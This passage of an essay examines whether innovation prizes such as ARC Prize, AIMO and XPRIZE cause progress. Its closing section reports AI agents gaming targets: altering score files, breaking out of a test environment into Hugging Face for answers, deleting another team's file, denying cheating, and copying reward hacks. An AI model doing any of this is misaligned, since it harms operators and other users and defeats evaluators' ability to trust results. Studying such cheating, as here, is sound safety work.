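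Older prizes fail the same test. According to Scientific American, seven of the nine entrants for the $25,000 Orteig Prize in the 1920s spent more than the prize money. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for the first private crewed spacecraft to reach 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. XPRIZE's *Mojave Aerospace Ventures Wins The Competition That Started It All* reports that the 26 teams invested over $100 million. That is the organiser's own figure, but Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, cites a separate estimate of $30 million for the winner alone.

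| Who spent | Prize money within reach | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 26 Ansari X Prize teams together | $10 million | Over $100 million |
| Scaled Composites, the X Prize winner | $10 million | About $30 million |
| Masten Space Systems, in a NASA lunar lander contest | $1.15 million won | About $2.5 million |
| DeepMind, for CASP14 | None | Perhaps $10 million on staff |
| NemoSkills, in the second AIMO round | $262,144 for first place | Perhaps $64,000 on the main computing, plus the time of seven employees |
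| OpenAI's o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1 | None | About $1.2 million at customer prices |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, twelve runs | None | About $359,000 at customer prices |

The last figure is the sum of the costs ARC Prize published in September. Testing one model at six effort settings and with two harnesses cost half as much as the $700,000 award, which the model could not win.

Tullock's formula also implies that 26 identical teams would together spend $100 million only if each valued winning at $104 million, ten times the purse. This is only a rough guide, because some teams presumably overrated their chances, and some benefits of taking part don't depend on winning. Kay lists knowledge, reputation and commercial opportunities among the motives for entering. Sponsors count on these motives, and some experts Kay cites recommend a purse of only a quarter to a third of the expected development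 cost.

For AI companies, the extra value is probably mostly publicity and an independent measure of their products. In 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores in their model documentation. NVIDIA's employees gave their AIMO prize money to charity, and the company sells the processors that others use for training. Few customers need a model that can play ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games without instructions, but a low score next to a competitor's high one is embarrassing. OpenAI investigated and publicly disputed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July 2026, even though the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

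Rivalry of this kind can raise spending a lot. Suppose one company values the top score at $10 million and its only opponent is a team that wants the $700,000 prize. In the lottery model, the company spends about $611,000 and the team $43,000, because the company would gain little by spending more against such a weak opponent. If two companies each value the top score at $10 million, they spend $2.5 million each, and doubling or halving the prize would hardly change what either spends.

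These sums overstate the cost of meeting the target when the work had another use. OpenAI would have developed o3 without the ARC puzzles, so only the test runs and the work on the 300 training puzzles were clearly done for the challenge. In contrast, nearly all the work on a Kaggle entry built around a vocabulary of 64 tokens was done for the challenge.

### Medals for farm machinery

Even when entrants spend more than the purse, the prize may not have produced anything new, since they might have done the same work without it. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) examines this problem using the Royal Agricultural Society of England's competitions from 1839 to 1939, in which 15,032 inventions, including ploughs and reapers, competed for 1,986 awards.

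The Society announced its prizes a year ahead and tested the machines thoroughly, some of them on working farms. It often chose areas where inventors were already busy, so many patents in those areas would not prove that the prizes had caused them. But from 1856 to 1872 it rotated the prizes among three groups of machines on a timetable set in 1855. Inventors are unlikely to have had their best ideas for harvesting machines by chance in just the years when those machines were due for prizes. If patents rose in whichever group was due, the prizes were probably the reason.

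Patents rose, and the prizes had larger effects in the rotation years than over the whole century. By one estimate, a gold medal was associated with a 23% increase in patents that their owners later renewed. Among inventors who never entered the competitions, the increase was 36%, perhaps because anyone could learn from the list of prizes which machines farmers wanted.

Medals mattered more to manufacturers than cash because they could advertise the Society's approval, while the average money prize was about a third of the price of one machine.

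Brunt and colleagues also checked whether inventors had just switched from working on other machines. Of the 454 people who entered at least twice in the rotation years, 95 changed category, and the announcement of a prize had no measurable effect on the odds of changing. The researchers acknowledge that some inventors may have held back finished ideas until their category came up, or taken out patents only because they were about to exhibit in public. Either would make the prizes' effect on invention look larger than it was.

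Competitors sometimes kept trying after no one met a target. In 1877 the Society withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough, then awarded it a year later to an improved version of a machine that had failed. DARPA's first race for driverless vehicles, in 2004, also ended without a winner. Kay reports that applications rose from 104 to 195 for the next race, though DARPA had also doubled the prize to $2 million.

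*Prestige and Profit*, a study of the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, found, however, that inventors of commercially valuable items usually took out patents and ignored the Society's prizes. At first the Society refused to reward patented inventions, whereas the agricultural society let winners keep their patents. This gives some reason to expect that a strict openness rule will drive away the entrants with the most valuable methods. In 2024, for example, MindsAI gave up $25,000 to keep its code private.

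The evidence on modern prizes is thin. In *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) found little quantitative evidence that prizes increase innovation, but concluded that prizes can attract private capital and that prestige is a stronger incentive than money. Challenge Works (2026) said that evidence was still emerging on whether innovations would have happened without a prize. It explains that researchers have trouble comparing prizes because they differ so much.

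### Would the progress have come anyway?

The AI prizes may have steered people towards cheap, open methods. They may instead have drawn in more money and engineering, much of it useful only for the test. Or perhaps they mostly recorded progress that would have happened without them. Each explanation fits much of the record, so the most useful evidence is evidence that fits one but not another.

The clearest sign that the prize's rules steered effort is the reuse of the ARChitects' published code. NVARC built on it, and several 2026 entrants then ran or retrained NVARC's system, while MindsAI's similar method stayed private until 2025. Unlike better free models, the openness rule, or at least the ARChitects' willingness to accept it, can explain why those teams started from that code.

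The paper prizes probably encouraged some unusual work too. Second prize in 2025 went to SOAR, which trains a language model on its own attempts to write programs for the puzzles. Case and Danger adapted AlexNot, their puzzle solver, which costs very little to run, to recover known equations from physics, biology and business from small amounts of noisy data. A method that also works on a second problem like this is not just fitted to the test. However, Case and Danger wanted to find out how far a system could get without neural networks, and they might have tried that without a prize.

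If a system is engineered for one test, its score should fall when the test changes. Vahdati and colleagues compared 82 approaches and found that all the main types lost half to two-thirds of their score from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. A harder test would also lower scores, but people found the two about equally hard, with the average person solving about 60% of the puzzles in a study of each.

The comparison is imperfect, because the two studies recruited different people and tested them differently. The organisers had also designed the new puzzles to defeat methods that worked on the old ones. Even so, the fall in scores suggests that a good part of the skill on ARC-AGI-1 was specific to its puzzles. The fall doesn't show that the prize money was responsible, since scores also fell steeply for commercial models, which could not win any of it.

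The best private score on ARC-AGI-1 rose more during the five months of the 2024 contest than in the four years before it. The prize may not account for all of that rise, because the organisers had also loosened the limits on computing and MindsAI already had an early form of the winning method.

The 2024 contest attracted only 57% more teams than the 2020 contest, although its purse was fifty times larger. As with the agricultural medals, cash was evidently not the main reason teams entered. Entrants may have worked harder for the larger prize, but nobody has published the records that would show whether they did.

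The prize money and the test also have separate effects. OpenAI could have run o3-preview on Chollet's puzzles without the prize, and DeepMind entered CASP with no prospect of payment. Companies apparently value a respected test with hidden answers, and Chollet had published his puzzles five years before the first big ARC prize. The contest publicised the puzzles and paid for a team to maintain them, which probably made companies care more about their scores. That effect came from the organisation, and only indirectly from the award for reaching 85%.

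On this evidence, teams would probably have reached the highest scores at about the same time without prize money, because those scores followed the general improvement of commercial and free models. The openness rules and paper awards had more influence, mainly on what small teams built and how quickly others could reuse it.

A sponsor could test this much better than outsiders can. It might prepare three benchmarks of similar difficulty and choose one at random each year to carry prize money, much as the agricultural society rotated its prizes. If scores rose faster on the chosen benchmark and did not slow on the others, the money would have produced additional progress. At present, the ARC organisers replace a test because AI systems are beating it, so the timing of each new target depends on the same progress that researchers want to explain.

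### The objection that prizes speed up AI

Anyone who thinks AI is developing too quickly has a reason to oppose these prizes. They encourage thousands of people to work on abilities that current systems lack, make successful methods public, and show large companies where their models are weak. Contests that reward low running costs speed up development further, because a method that is 68 times cheaper lets its owner run 68 times as many copies for the same money.

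The ARC organisers write in *ARC Prize 2025* that the contest exists "to inspire and reward open AGI progress". They argue that without prizes for published work, the leading companies would make the important discoveries and keep them secret. They also believe that a good test shows everyone how far AI has come and what it still lacks.

Openness is meant to address the worry that a few companies will control AI. It does little for someone worried about how fast AI is advancing, because those companies can also read the published code and have far more computing power to run it. Measurement is easier to defend. When o3-preview passed 85%, governments and the public learned about a large jump in ability from an outside test on hidden problems, months before OpenAI sold a model of that kind.

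The organisers may also have thought they had plenty of time. In January 2026 they described machines that adapt very efficiently and produce major innovations as "firmly within the realm of science fiction". By September, GPT-6 Astra was beating the human baseline on nearly every level of their new games. Playing games efficiently falls far short of major innovation, but the organisers had built ARC-AGI-3 to measure that kind of efficiency.

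The strength of the objection depends on how much of the progress the prizes caused. If commercial models would have reached these scores anyway, the prizes did little to speed up research, and the organisers can claim little credit for advancing the field. They can't easily argue both that a small purse changed the direction of AI research and that it was too small to speed it up. The prizes probably had little influence on the leading companies. They influenced smaller teams more, and most likely did speed up those teams' work.

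AIxCC should be judged separately because DARPA wanted faster progress on defending software. Attackers as well as defenders can use the finalists' published systems to find flaws. The systems also repair flaws, and the contest gave three times as many points for a repair as for proving that a flaw existed.

### AI agents with a fixed target

So far the contestants have been people who build AI systems. An AI agent, a model that plans and acts through software tools, can also be told to reach a target score on its own. One might hope that a modest target would keep the agent from doing more than it needs to, since a person who needs only 85% can stop there.

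Researchers who study satisficing agents have explained why this doesn't have to happen. Suppose an agent has three plans and counts any score of 85% or more as complete success and anything less as failure.

| Plan | Chance of reaching 85% |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems on the computer provided | 90% |
| Break into other computers and solve the problems there | 96% |
| Alter the file that records the score | 99% |

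An agent that maximises its chance of success alters the file because it can always make reaching 85% a little more certain, even though it gains nothing from scoring higher. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in *Superintelligence* (2014) about a machine that has to make a fixed number of paper clips and never stops checking its count.

Satisficing in Simon's sense doesn't solve the problem either, because a success threshold doesn't restrict which methods the agent may use. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success rejects the honest plan and takes whichever of the other two it thinks of first. If the threshold is 90%, the honest plan qualifies, but so do the other two.

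Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). Her agent starts from the plans that people would ordinarily use and picks at random from, say, the most promising tenth. If one ordinary plan in 1,000 involves tampering, the agent will tamper at most once in 100 choices, however well tampering works. This protection depends on tampering being rare among the ordinary plans.

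Present-day agents don't calculate in this way, and whether they cheat has to be tested by experiment. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates for the newest models were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Among slightly older models, the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

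Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, given the narrow goal of freeing some space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested models for cheating and found that all of them cheated without being prompted to. The models did not reliably admit it when asked. The tasks resemble a contest because the model has to find a hidden string of text inside a simulated computer system. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

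In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Organisers who keep a test set on a machine connected to the internet can no longer assume that entrants won't try to access it.

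The ban on internet access in the ARC and AIMO contests also prevents an agent from looking for answers or extra computing elsewhere. AIxCC restricted network access too. A budget that the machine enforces is much stronger than one the agent is only told to follow.

Like people, agents cheat at contests, and both may do so because the check on their work rewards the appearance of success. But in the lottery model, entrants pay for their own effort and keep the prize. An agent spends its operator's money and wins nothing, so neither the size of the prize nor the cost of trying directly limits its effort. It stops when its training, its instructions or its operator's software makes it stop, rather than because searching is tiresome, as it is for Simon's house seller.

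Punishment also works differently on AI agents than on human teams. A team that loses its place for cheating has a reputation to protect next year, and its rivals learn from the example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what agents learn from example, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

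Rejecting the cheat helped less than one would expect. Most agents copied a cheat labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Agents also kept cheating on new tasks. On a problem with no record of earlier work, 70% of the agents that had once seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

These experiments put agents in teams with a shared record, which encourages copying, so the rates are weak evidence of how an agent working alone would behave. They do suggest that when a contest entry consists of many cooperating agents, disqualifying one dishonest attempt won't be enough if other agents can still read it. An organiser who publishes every submission may also be teaching next year's agents how to cheat.
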